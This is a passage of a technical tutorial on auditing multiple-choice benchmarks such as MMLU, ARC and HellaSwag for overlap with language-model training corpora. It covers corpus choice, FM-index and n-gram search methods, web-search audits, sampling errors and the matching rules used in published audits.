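# Auditing multiple-choice benchmarks for overlap with training data

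## What an overlap audit measures

Developers compare language models by testing them on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publishing the share that each model gets right. They also train these models on text from the web, which includes many benchmark questions. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. To check for this, researchers conduct an overlap audit, in which they search a large body of text for a benchmark's questions and report the share they find, called the overlap rate. The rate describes the benchmark and the text searched, and it is harder to determine whether it also bears on a particular model's score.

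### Items, scores and training text

An item is one benchmark question with its answer options and correct answer. The stem is the question text alone. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical item with the stem "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" Its options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the correct answer is luster.

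Researchers can read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question in more than one way. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the model up to five solved examples, then the new question with its options, then the word "Answer:". They took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li (2023) instead computed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and took the option with the lowest value. Both methods score accuracy, the number of correct choices divided by the number of items, and blind guessing among four options yields about 25%. Neither method shows how the model arrived at its choice, so a remembered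 answer counts the same as one the model worked out.

A model's pretraining corpus is the text it first trains on. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages published in dated releases, but most of a release never reaches a model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters used to make C4, a widely used corpus, from the April 2019 release. The filters removed lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words. They also removed pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained any word from a list of obscenities, or were rated less than 99% likely to be English by a language detector. The English part of the release had 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4 has 156 billion.

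Other developers use a classifier to select pages. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained one for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to distinguish curated text, such as Wikipedia, from raw web crawl. They kept mostly the pages it scored highly, then removed near-duplicates. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) combines rules on page length with classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content.

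These filters affect what an audit can find. If a web page prints the mineral question with each option on its own line, the C4 rules keep the stem, because it ends in a question mark, but remove the one-word options. A classifier that favours educational pages could instead keep whole quiz pages that are rare on the web at large.

### An item and its copy

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for very large corpora and used it to look for benchmark items. One item from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, turned up on a web page in a Common Crawl release from early 2025:

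| Part of the item | In MMLU | On the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Opens with "Increasing the credit period from 30 to 60 days" and asks for the likely result, given that all competitors have done the same | The same sentence, with a colon at the end |
| First option | "an increase in the average collection period" | The same words, with the label A |
| Second option | "a decrease in bad debt losses" | The same words, with the label B |
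| Third option | "an increase in sales" | The same words, with the label C |
| Fourth option | "higher profits" | The same words, with the label D |
| Correct answer | The first option | "Ans: A", directly after the options |

A model trained on this page was exposed to both the question and its solution. Other copies reveal less about the answer. Xu and colleagues also found a page with a school science question about the best unit for the distance between galaxies. It includes the stem and all four options but no answer key, so nothing on the page identifies "light-year" as the correct option.

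Dodge and colleagues distinguish input-only overlap, where the corpus contains the question without its correct answer, from input-and-label overlap, where it contains both. The second kind is more serious because a model can memorise the pair. In their view, input-only overlap can still matter when a test is meant to show what a model can do with few or no examples of the task.

Li found the answer beside the question for most of the MMLU items that had copies online, although Li's search queries already contained the answer and so favoured such pages. Xu and colleagues searched for the question text alone and had a language model sort the matches from all their benchmarks. Most of those copies also came with the answer. MMLU's sources would suggest a different result. When MMLU came out, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most of its questions came from PDFs or from websites that keep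 questions and answers on separate pages, which would make input-only overlap more likely.

### Where benchmark questions come from

Eight multiple-choice benchmarks matter most here, and they differ a good deal in origin.

- MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate and medical exams.
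- ARC has 7,787 school science questions from standardized tests, in an Easy and a Challenge set. About two thirds came from a content partner that Clark and colleagues leave unnamed, and most of the rest from US state exams.
- HellaSwag asks for the right continuation of a short passage. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the passages and true endings from WikiHow articles and video captions, and generated the wrong endings by machine.
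- OpenBookQA has about 6,000 questions, which Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, built around 1,326 elementary science facts.
- CommonsenseQA has 12,247 five-option questions. Crowdworkers wrote them from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, according to the survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).
- WinoGrande asks which of two candidates fits a blank in a sentence, and people wrote its items from scratch.
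- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. Crowdworkers wrote the items, in part from web pages.
- GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which subject experts wrote for the benchmark.

A benchmark's source partly predicts how much it overlaps with training data. Among the six benchmarks that Li compared, the ones made from exams had the most overlap and WinoGrande had the least. HellaSwag had more than CommonsenseQA, which Li attributes to WikiHow being a more popular source than ConceptNet. Six benchmarks is a small sample, and they differ in more than their sources, but the Portuguese corpus fits the pattern. Among the benchmarks checked against it, only two sets of Brazilian university entrance exams overlapped considerably. Teachers, students and quiz sites repost exam questions whether or not they are in a benchmark.

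Questions written from scratch are not in training data at first, but they may enter it later. Dodge and colleagues describe two ways a benchmark can end up in a web crawl. Its makers may have taken its text from the web, or somebody may have uploaded the benchmark afterwards. Xu and colleagues add that new datasets reuse items from old ones, and that papers and blogs quote benchmark questions as examples. One GPQA question entered Common Crawl because a blogger published it, with permission, to show how hard the benchmark was.

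### Four claims that need different evidence

Reports of overlap tend to shift between different claims. The weakest is that the text of an item appears in a public corpus. Overlap in the strict sense means only this, and it does not depend on any model. A search can establish it, provided that someone checks that the matches are real copies.

Showing that an item was in a particular model's training data requires the data itself or a reliable record of it. Strictly, only this presence in the training data is contamination, though many papers, including that of Dodge and colleagues, use the word for any overlap. Few outsiders have such access, so they rely on inference. Li reasons that an item which appears verbatim in Common Crawl was very likely in the pretraining data of models from the same years. This is a fair rule of thumb, but crawled text can be dropped before training. C4 kept about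 a ninth of the English text in its release. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on only 40% of the Common Crawl documents that had passed their filters but audited all of them, so some of the items they flagged may match only documents that were not used in training.

Testing whether a model learned from an item requires examining the model's behaviour, because a single copy in a huge corpus may leave no usable trace. Better evidence would be that the model can complete the item word for word from its opening, or that the item is far more probable under the model than comparable text from outside the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried something like this in 2020. They reasoned that if GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions, those questions should be unusually probable under the model and its accuracy on them should be high. They instead found a correlation of −0.43 between average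 log probability and accuracy when the prompt held no solved examples, and took this as a sign that the model had not memorised the exact questions. However, each data point was an average over a whole subject with at least a hundred test questions, which can easily hide a handful of memorised items.

Readers of a leaderboard usually care about a stronger claim, that the overlap raised the score. Testing this requires knowing what the same model would have scored without the exposure, which nobody can observe for a finished model. The usual substitute is to compare the items an audit flags with the rest, but this can mislead because the two groups may differ in difficulty. When Brown and colleagues left out the flagged items in PIQA, GPT-3's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, and a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall. They therefore suspected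 that the cause was not memorisation but that the items crowdworkers had copied from the web were easier, though they could not prove it.

An experiment can supply the missing comparison between scores with and without exposure to the answers. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made 2,048 groups of new programming tasks whose right answers depend on private information that no model could work out. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the answers to the opposite half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Accuracy rose with exposure for both models and in both programming languages, which shows that exposure can raise scores. However, the exposure was heavy, with every answer record repeated 32 times, and the size of the effect varied with the model and the kind of task. The experiment therefore doesn't give a figure that can be subtracted from another model's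 score.

### From self-audits to outside audits

The GPT-3 audit of 2020 measured overlap that Brown and colleagues had meant to remove. They had tried to decontaminate the training data by deleting text that matched benchmark items, but a bug left much of that text in place and retraining would have cost too much. For the audit, they flagged every item that shared an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, with any training document, and set n between 8 and 13 for ordinary benchmarks. Then they scored GPT-3 again on the clean subset, the items without a match. On a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half of the items. Many of these flags were harmless. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, for example, every match they inspected contained the source passage but not the questions or answers. Most of the multiple-choice benchmarks had few flags, with 31 of 1,144 items in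 ARC-Challenge, 152 of 10,042 in HellaSwag and none of 1,267 in WinoGrande. PIQA had more, with 526 of 1,838. The clean score was mostly close to the full score, and Brown and colleagues concluded that either their method overcounted or contamination had little effect.

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the search, because the company did not release the corpus. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues searched C4 instead and published a copy that anyone could download. They looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and found between 2% and 54% of the test inputs, depending on the benchmark and the part of the item. The lowest figure was for the questions in QNLI, and the highest was for the Wikipedia sentences paired with them. Their search included none of the eight benchmarks above, but other outside auditors soon checked several of them. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia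 and colleagues (2023) checked open corpora for documents that contain all the input fields of a test item. Li complained that developers' own reports were incomplete, with Llama 2's covering two of more than twenty benchmarks, and searched for items from six benchmarks using Bing and the Common Crawl index, at a cost of about $900. By June 2024, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, had gathered 566 reports from 23 contributors in a public database, and warned that differences in method made the reports hard to compare.

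## Choosing a corpus and making it searchable

The text an auditor searches limits what they can conclude about a model. A few developers publish their models' training data, and an auditor can search it directly. Most keep it private, so the auditor searches a public corpus that probably resembles it. An auditor who lacks the hardware to index a corpus can send the benchmark questions to a web search engine.

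### Models with open training data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models released with the data for every stage of training. Pretraining used a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining added 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve maths, code and question answering. Post-training used examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. EleutherAI's Pythia models are an older example, trained on the Pile, a public corpus of text up to 2020.

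If an auditor finds a benchmark item in a model's known training data, the model is contaminated in the strict sense. Finding no match is evidence that the data contains no copies close enough for the search to catch.

The auditor still has to pick the right files. The Olmo 3 release includes both the mixes, which are the tokens used in training, and the larger pools from which the developers drew them. The pretraining pool alone has 9 trillion tokens. A match in a pool may come from a document that never entered the mix. A mix can also repeat documents, so counting copies in the pool doesn't show how often the model trained on an item.

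Later training stages also matter, although they use far less text. Li criticised OpenAI's audit of GPT-4 for covering the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if undisclosed midtraining data contains the evaluation questions, reinforcement learning can appear to work as well with meaningless rewards as with correct ones.

Releases also vary in how open they are. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) published six models with 21.6 TB of training data. For midtraining and post-training, they provide pipelines for regenerating the data. If a pipeline uses a language model to write text, a second run may produce different wording, and an exact search of the new text could miss an item that was in the original. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, but the largest trained on 15.1 trillion, with a change of mix partway through,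 so an audit of one model may not hold for the others.

### Public stand-ins

When a model's training data is private, the usual substitutes are DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu and Common Crawl itself. DCLM-baseline contains 16.7 TB of web text, selected for quality from about a decade of crawls ending in 2022. FineWeb-Edu contains pages selected because they look educational. A raw Common Crawl release includes pages that both filters would remove, but most developers would remove many of them too.

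The choice of corpus can change the result considerably. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of up to a million documents from several corpora. For SciQ, a benchmark of science questions, they found matching text for 4.9% of items in FineWeb-Edu and 0.6% in DCLM. They attribute the higher figure to FineWeb-Edu's educational filter, which favours encyclopedic passages like those supplied with the questions. The better stand-in for a model's training data is the corpus whose filters were more like the developer's, but outsiders often don't know what filters the developer used.

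A match in a stand-in corpus makes it likely, but not certain, that a model trained on similar crawls was exposed to the item. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the model was not exposed, because developers also use text that no public corpus contains, such as the crowdsourced data and non-public databases Li mentions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *WirelessMathBench-XL*. (The first author is not the Li of the 2023 audit.) Their benchmark contains 4,027 maths problems, some of them multiple-choice, from research papers on wireless communications. They searched for the problems in RedPajama-arXiv, a public collection of papers from the arXiv repository, and labelled those without a match "zero-hit". They note that none of the proprietary models they tested was trained on exactly this collection, so the label applies only to the collection.

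### Indexing the corpus

Reading a whole corpus for every query is too slow. At 1.2 GB per second, the speed of Xu and colleagues' disks, one pass over DCLM-baseline takes almost four hours. An index avoids this by doing the slow work once, in advance.

A suffix array is the simplest index that can find strings of any length. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts. Here is the result for the word "banana", with a dollar sign as an end marker that sorts before every letter:

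| Row | Suffix | Starts at position | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

Suppose that an auditor wants to find "ana". All suffixes that begin with it are in one block, rows 3 and 4. To find the block, the program compares the query with the middle row, discards half the table and repeats. For a text of a trillion characters, it takes about 40 steps to locate each end of the block. The number of rows in the block is the number of occurrences, here two, and the third column gives their positions.

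The program stores the start position of every suffix and reads the suffix itself from the text. For a text of up to a trillion characters, each position takes 5 bytes, while an ordinary English letter takes one. Xu and colleagues put the index of infini-gram, an earlier system that used a suffix array, at six times the size of the text.

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini introduced in 2000 and which biologists use to search genomes. The index is built from a table of the text's rotations in sorted order. It keeps the table's last column, called the Burrows-Wheeler transform, in compressed form, and discards most of the start positions and the text itself. For the text "banana$", the last column is "annb$aa".

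The search relies on a regularity in the table. Occurrences of a letter have the same order in the last column as they do among the first letters of the sorted suffixes. The second "n" in the last column, for example, is the same "n" of "banana" that begins the second suffix starting with "n". This lets the program search for "ana" from its last letter to its first:

1. The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
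2. The characters before them are "n", "n" and "b". The two matches are the first and second "n" in the column, so they lead to the first and second rows that begin with "n", rows 6 and 7. These are the suffixes that begin with "na".
3. The characters before those are "a" and "a", the second and third "a" in the column. They lead to the second and third rows that begin with "a", rows 3 and 4.

Two rows remain, so "ana" occurs twice. In general, the program goes from row i to row LF(i) = C(c) + rank(c, i). The character in the last column of row i is c, C(c) is the number of characters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in the last column up to and including row i. For row 3, c is "n", five characters sort before it, and it is the second "n" in the column, so the program goes to row 5 + 2 = 7.

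The same rule recovers the start positions and text that the index discarded. If the index kept start positions only for rows 1, 4 and 7, the program locates row 3 by moving to row 7, whose start position is 3. Each move goes back one character in the text, so row 3 starts at position 4. If the program starts at row 1 and keeps moving, it reads the original word backwards from the last column, as "a", "n", "a", "n", "a", "b". To begin in the middle of a long text, it uses another sparse table that links text positions to rows.

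The compressed column uses short codes for frequent characters and takes about 2.1 bits per character of web text, compared with 8 for plain storage. This makes it about 0.26 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues also keep every 32nd start position and every 64th entry of the reverse table, which brings the total to 0.44 times the size of the text. Keeping fewer positions and entries would save space but slow the search.

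They compare this with three other kinds of index: the suffix automaton, a graph that represents every string in the text; the suffix array; and Elasticsearch, the search engine that *What's In My Big Data?* uses to find documents and count matches. The last column below applies each ratio to the 46 TB that Xu and colleagues indexed.

| Type of index | Text indexed | Index size relative to text | Index size for 46 TB |
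|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 1.3 TB | 29 times | about 1,330 TB |
| Suffix array | 12 TB | 6 times | about 280 TB |
| Elasticsearch | 35 TB | about 2 times | about 90 TB |
| FM-index | 46 TB | 0.44 times | 20 TB |

The 46 TB consist of the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Indexing all of it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TiB of memory. Xu and colleagues split the text into 75 parts and indexed each separately, so 75 machines could have finished in 19 hours. They estimate that the whole of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

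Queries are slower than with a suffix array. Counting a 50-character string in DCLM-baseline takes 1.7 seconds on average. Retrieving 3,000 characters takes 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds in infini-gram, because the program has to rebuild the passage one character at a time. An audit that checks several dozen strings per question would need about a minute for each question if it ran the searches one after another.

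Infini-gram mini also finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses a copy if even one letter is capitalized differently. (Searches that tolerate small changes come later.) It can't efficiently search for two separate strings in the same document, such as a stem and its correct answer, so the auditor has to find the stem first, retrieve the text around it and look for the answer there.

Once the index exists, anyone can use it to check another benchmark without processing the corpus again. Xu and colleagues offer a public search page and an API. Users can submit new benchmarks to Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which publishes results for each corpus. An auditor with a laptop can therefore search tens of terabytes, if one of the indexed corpora suits the model in question.

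### Indexing the benchmark

A benchmark is tiny compared with a corpus, so an auditor can also index the benchmark and read the corpus once from start to finish. To find "ana" in "banana", a program stores "ana" in memory, checks each three-letter sequence in the longer word ("ban", "ana", "nan" and "ana"), and counts two matches. Real audits do the same with n-grams of words or tokens.

Li and colleagues set n to 13. They converted their problems to lower case, removed formatting commands and extra spaces, and cut the text into about 311,000 distinct 13-grams. They turned each 13-gram into a hash, a short number computed from the text, and built a table linking each hash to the problems that contained the 13-gram. Sixteen parallel processes read the corpus, hashed its 13-grams in the same way and looked them up in the table. When a hash matched, the program added one to the count for each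 linked problem and saved the matching words, up to a limit. The search covered 12.9 billion 13-grams from the corpus and needed about 6 GB of memory on one workstation.

The memory needed depends on the size of the benchmark, so a larger corpus only makes the search take longer. This can add a lot of time, since DCLM-baseline contains very roughly 200 times as many 13-grams as the collection Li and colleagues searched. But one pass through the corpus can check many benchmarks. Kim and colleagues put 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks into a single table.

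Several organisations distribute tools of this kind. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* describes one that computes the n-grams of the test questions and then counts how often each occurs in a corpus. The Allen Institute for AI's *Decon*, included in the Olmo 3 release, looks for training documents that contain evaluation questions. Its documentation gives a typical example, a web document in which physics questions about lenses and mirrors run together with their answer options. Decon samples and counts tokens to keep the search fast, and it produces the same report each time it runs on the same data. The example settings for the Python version use runs of five tokens and a score threshold of 0.8. Decon can also decontaminate the data by writing a cleaned copy.

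A research group that expects to check many benchmarks over several years will do better to index the corpus, because each new benchmark then requires only new queries. A developer who has to read through the training data anyway can check it against a list of benchmarks in the same pass, without storing an index of many terabytes. But checking a benchmark published later means reading all the data again.

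With an FM-index, an auditor can search again for a longer string, a shorter one or only the answer, and retrieve the surrounding text each time. A benchmark-side search passes over the corpus once and leaves only what the program saved. Li and colleagues saved the number of matches, the number of documents and a sample of the matching words for each problem, so they would have to go back to the corpus to see the rest of a document. A benchmark-side search is more flexible about format, however, because it can remove capitalization, markup and odd spacing from both texts before comparing them, while an FM-index contains the text exactly as the auditor indexed it.

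Searching from the benchmark side also makes it easier to audit private data. Li and colleagues point out that a company can run their program on its own corpus without showing it to anyone. The company could then publish the count for each item. Outsiders would have to trust that the company searched all its data, but they would know the method and could compare results between companies.

### Searching the web instead

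In 2023, Li wanted to audit models from several developers but judged that searching the contents of Common Crawl, which was growing by 20 TB a month, was not feasible. Li instead used Bing to search the web, then checked whether Common Crawl had visited the pages Bing found.

First, Li turned each item into a sentence that contained the correct answer. For example, one MMLU question has a blank for the flaw that some people saw in Anderson's ACT theory. Li filled the blank with the correct option, "untestable and thus, of uncertain scientific value", and left out the other three. If a question had no blank, Li put the answer after it. A program then searched Bing for the sentence and compared it with the pages returned, using a similarity score that tolerates small changes in wording.

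Next, Li looked up the URLs of the matching pages in Common Crawl's URL index, which takes up 2.5 TB, far less than the pages themselves. This step kept 4,077 of the 4,285 MMLU items that Bing had found online, but only 14 of the 54 WinoGrande matches.

Li also limited the search to dates that fitted each model. For Meta's first two generations of Llama models, the window ran from 2017 to 2020. For models whose developers had not disclosed the dates of their data, it ran from 2017 to the release date, which gave Mistral 7B, released in October 2023, a window of almost seven years. Changing the window from 2017–2020 to October 2020–October 2023 raised the share of MMLU items that Li flagged from 8.7% to 29.1%. Choosing a suitable window is difficult even when a developer gives a date. Meta put the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining data at September 2022, so Li's window was probably too short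 for that model.

At about $15 per thousand queries, Li's $900 paid for about 60,000 queries, or about two for each of the 29,000 items. This is much cheaper than running a large server for 50 days, but the evidence is weaker. Microsoft doesn't disclose how Bing selects pages, so an item without a match may still be online. Bing also limits the length of a query, which rules out benchmarks with long passages. And the address check doesn't compare text. Common Crawl may have saved a version of the page without the question, for example one from before somebody added it.

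Nobody can repeat Li's procedure exactly, because Microsoft shut down the Bing Search APIs, the interfaces through which programs could query Bing, on August 11, 2025, according to its *Bing Search API retirement* notice. Microsoft directs customers to a service that supplies web results to AI agents while they write a response. This is not a direct replacement, because an auditor needs a list of pages and control over their dates. It also costs between 40% and 483% more, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025), which would raise Li's bill to between $1,260 and $5,250. Another search engine could take Bing's place, but its results would not be comparable with those of 2023. For most purposes, a public index such as infini-gram mini is now the better choice for an auditor without much hardware, because other people can run the same query on the same text.

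### Sampled, repackaged and later corpora

Searching only part of a corpus can make a benchmark look almost clean. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million documents from a 630-million-document version of DCLM and found matching text for 0.64% of MMLU items and 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items. Xu and colleagues searched all of DCLM-baseline and flagged 27.7% of MMLU items and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge items. The two teams used different matching rules and somewhat different sets of items, which may account for part of the gap, but a sample as small as Kim's would miss most copies under any rule.

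An item counts as found if even one copy turns up. If a corpus has k copies of an item and an auditor searches a random sample containing a fraction f of the documents, the chance of finding the item is 1 − (1 − f)^k. When f is 1/630, an item with a single copy has a 0.16% chance of being found, and an item needs about 440 copies to have a 50% chance. The sample therefore mostly contains items that people have copied very often.

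The auditor also can't correct the rate by scaling it up, because multiplying 0.64% by 630 gives about 400% of MMLU, an impossible result. A sample can give a fair estimate of how many documents contain benchmark text, but not of how many benchmark items appear somewhere in the corpus. Kim and colleagues also scanned all 630 million documents and found that 0.13% of them, about 800,000, shared a 13-gram with at least one benchmark.

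Sampling the benchmark is much less of a problem than sampling the corpus. Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 MMLU test questions but searched the full corpus for each one. This leaves an ordinary sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way for a rate of 27.7%.

Another mistake is to search several copies of the same text and treat matching results as independent confirmation. Li and colleagues planned to search the arXiv papers in three public collections, RedPajama, Dolma and ProofPile-2, but then noticed that Dolma's files matched RedPajama's file list one to one. ProofPile-2 also had the same papers, in the same order and with the same identifiers. When they searched both RedPajama and ProofPile-2, they got identical counts for every problem, including all 174 that had any match.

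Web corpora can raise a milder form of this problem. C4, DCLM-baseline and FineWeb-Edu all come from Common Crawl, so the same web page may be in more than one of them. An item that matches in all three may therefore have been on only one page, which passed three different sets of filters. An auditor can check this by comparing the URLs of the matching documents.

Xu and colleagues found no copies of GPQA questions in DCLM-baseline, which ends in 2022, but found four in a crawl from January 2025. These four matches alone do not show whether the questions were available to a model whose training data ended in 2023. The copies may have been posted after that, or the pages may have been online for ten years. Common Crawl's older releases can help determine which. If a release from before the model's training cutoff has the same page with the same question, the item was available in time.

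A corpus can also be too old for the benchmark. The RedPajama collection that Li and colleagues searched ends in March 2023, but about two thirds of the papers behind their problems date from 2024 or 2025. Problems from those papers could match only by coincidence or through related papers. Li and colleagues found no match for 95.7% of their problems, and the age of the collection explains only a small part of that figure. Even among test problems from papers that predate the end of the collection, they flagged only 5.6%, compared with 3.1% for later papers. For problems from the later papers, though, the lack of a match is weak evidence that a model trained on papers from 2025 has not seen the source.

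## Deciding when a question counts as found

An index can show whether a corpus contains a given string. But a benchmark item has several parts, and copies on web pages often have a changed word, a missing option or different punctuation. The auditor has to choose which part of the item to search for, which differences to ignore, and how much of the text must turn up before the item counts as found. These choices can decide the result. For example, if a page copies a 24-word question with one word changed, some published rules count the item as found and others don't.

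### Which text to search for

Xu and colleagues search for the stem alone. They reason that a question usually contains enough detail to identify an item, while its answer may be a single word or number. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, they search for the accompanying passage.

A stem search finds a copy whether or not the page gives the answer, but it only works if the stem is distinctive. The ARC question "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is long and specific enough that a match is unlikely to be an accident. The CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" is more likely to match by accident. Xu and colleagues found it on a page of unconnected sentences, between "I am your friend" and "I am not exaggerating". A stem such as "Which of the following statements is true?" is even less useful because many different items can share it.

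Blanks in a question can make a search miss copies of it. A stem may mark its blank with underscores, while a web page prints dots or the missing words, so any search string that includes the blank fails to match. Xu and colleagues search for strings of 50 characters. If a stem has fewer than 50 characters on each side of its blank, every such string includes the blank, and a page with the completed sentence can't match. Every WinoGrande item has a blank, and none of the 1,000 they checked reached their threshold in any corpus. They don't say why. The blanks may be part of the reason, but people also wrote these items from scratch, so there may have been few copies to find.

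Li's queries avoid this problem because they already include the correct option. Li flagged 14 WinoGrande items this way, though in a search of different text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) also adds the correct option to the question. The extra words make short stems more distinctive. For example, a page of unconnected sentences is unlikely to have "supermarket" right after the question about vegetables.

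The drawback is that the method can miss input-only overlap, where a page has the question but not the answer, whenever the answer makes up more than a quarter of the query. The stem of the MMLU item about Anderson's ACT theory has 11 words, and its correct option has seven. A page that prints only the stem therefore contains 11 of the 18 words in Li's query, or 61%, not counting any common words from the answer that happen to appear nearby. Li requires 75%, so this copy would probably go unflagged.

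In HellaSwag, the correct ending can be nearly as long as the passage before it. One example from Singh and colleagues has 17 words of context and 14 in the correct ending. They distinguish matches within the context, matches within the ending and matches that run across the boundary. For HellaSwag and PIQA, matches within the ending best predicted which items models did better on. They suspect this is because they scored these two benchmarks by taking the most probable ending as the model's answer, rather than having the model pick a letter. A phrase from the correct ending may raise that ending's probability even if the model saw the phrase in an unrelated document. Singh and colleagues question whether such a match should count as contamination at all, since it may only expose a weakness of this scoring method.

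Kim and colleagues search for everything the model sees during the test, including any passage, the question and all the options, without marking which option is correct. This lengthens the mineral question from 13 words to 17. But the vegetable question has only 11 words even with its five options, so a rule that requires a run of 13 words can never flag it.

Wrong options can also lower the share of an item that matches its source. The original article behind a HellaSwag item contains the context and the true ending, but not the wrong endings. If the three wrong endings in the pocket-knife item were as long as the right one, the full item would have 73 words, and a perfect copy of the source would cover 31 of them, or 42%. Kim and colleagues could still find the copy because they need only one matching run, but a rule that requires most of the text to match would miss it.

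Including passages has a different drawback, as it can produce matches that reveal little about whether a model could have memorised answers. BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Kim and colleagues found matching text for 11.25% of its items in their FineWeb-Edu sample, the highest rate for any benchmark they searched. They attribute the matches to the passages, which the model receives during the test anyway and which don't carry the yes-or-no label.

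For most multiple-choice benchmarks, it is best to search the training data for the question stem first. The auditor can then check the surrounding text for the answer and report input-only overlap (the stem alone) separately from input-and-label overlap (the stem with its answer). The search text also needs to include the correct option if the stem is very short, and any blank in the stem needs to be filled in.

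### Capitals, punctuation and spacing

Many programs normalise the item and the corpus, converting both to a common form, before comparing them. The GPT-3 audit changed all letters to lower case and removed punctuation, according to Singh and colleagues. Kim and colleagues remove punctuation and split the text at spaces but keep capitals. They also apply NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces variant characters with ordinary ones. For example, it turns the joined "ﬁ" found in some PDFs into the letters "f" and "i".

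Xu and colleagues don't normalise the text, which can greatly change the overlap score. They take a 50-character string starting at each word, as long as 50 characters remain. The stem "The flaw in Anderson's ACT theory was that some considered it", followed by a blank, yields four strings, all of which include the apostrophe in "Anderson's". If a page has a curly apostrophe where the benchmark has a straight one, none of the four match, and the score falls from 100% to zero. A program that removes punctuation would treat the two versions as identical.

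Normalisation can also remove real differences. Deleting punctuation turns "3.5" into "35", and lowercasing turns "US" into "us". Singh and colleagues found one case, Pythia models on TriviaQA (a benchmark of open-ended trivia questions), where two rules without normalisation did better than two with it. Normalisation may be the reason, but the rules also differed in other ways. Removing punctuation and extra spaces is still a sensible default because formatting changes are so common on web pages, provided that somebody inspects the matches.

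Audits also differ in the unit they count. Brown and colleagues counted words in the GPT-3 audit, while Singh and colleagues counted tokens. A tokenizer often splits a long or rare word into several tokens, so a run of eight tokens usually covers fewer than eight words. Two audits that both report n = 8 may therefore apply different standards.

### The matching rules

Most matching rules first split the item into n-grams and search the corpus for each one. An item with L words has L − n + 1 n-grams. The rules differ in how they use the matches to decide whether the item counts as found.

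Brown and colleagues used the simplest rule for GPT-3, which counts a question as found if it shares even one n-gram of 8 to 13 words with the training data. Kim and colleagues used the same rule with n fixed at 13.

For PaLM, a language model from 2022, Google required a larger share of the item to match:

overlap score = 8-grams found in the corpus / (L − 7)

An item was contaminated if the score was at least 70%. (Both Li and Singh and colleagues describe the rule with 8-grams, although an overview of earlier audits by Singh and colleagues lists 13 tokens.)

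This score is very sensitive to small edits, because neighbouring n-grams overlap. A word in the middle of an item belongs to eight 8-grams, and changing it breaks all of them. To stay above 70% after one such change, an item needs at least 34 words, which give 27 8-grams. Many multiple-choice stems are shorter.

Meta's audit of Llama 2 counted tokens instead of n-grams:

overlap score = tokens inside any match / L

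Here L is the number of tokens, and a match had to be at least 10 tokens long. A changed token now removes only one token from the measured overlap, instead of several n-grams, provided that the text on each side is long enough to match on its own. Meta also allowed up to four mismatched tokens within a match (the skip budget). Singh and colleagues describe a procedure for finding such matches that resembles BLAST, a tool for comparing gene sequences. The procedure finds a short exact match and extends it in both directions, skipping mismatches until it has used up the budget.

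The mismatch limit allows for substituted words but not inserted ones. If a page adds a word, every later word moves one place along, and the program compares each with the wrong word. It soon exceeds the limit and has to treat the rest of the text as a separate match.

If the threshold is zero and the program allows no mismatches, the token rule flags the same items as the GPT-3 rule for the same n, because a single match raises the score above zero. At higher thresholds, the token rule has a different weakness, because it adds up matches from anywhere in the corpus. Suppose a 24-word item consists of three common eight-word phrases, each on a different web page. With n = 8, all 24 words are inside a match, so the score is 100% even though no page contains the whole question.

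Singh and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this by counting only the longest match:

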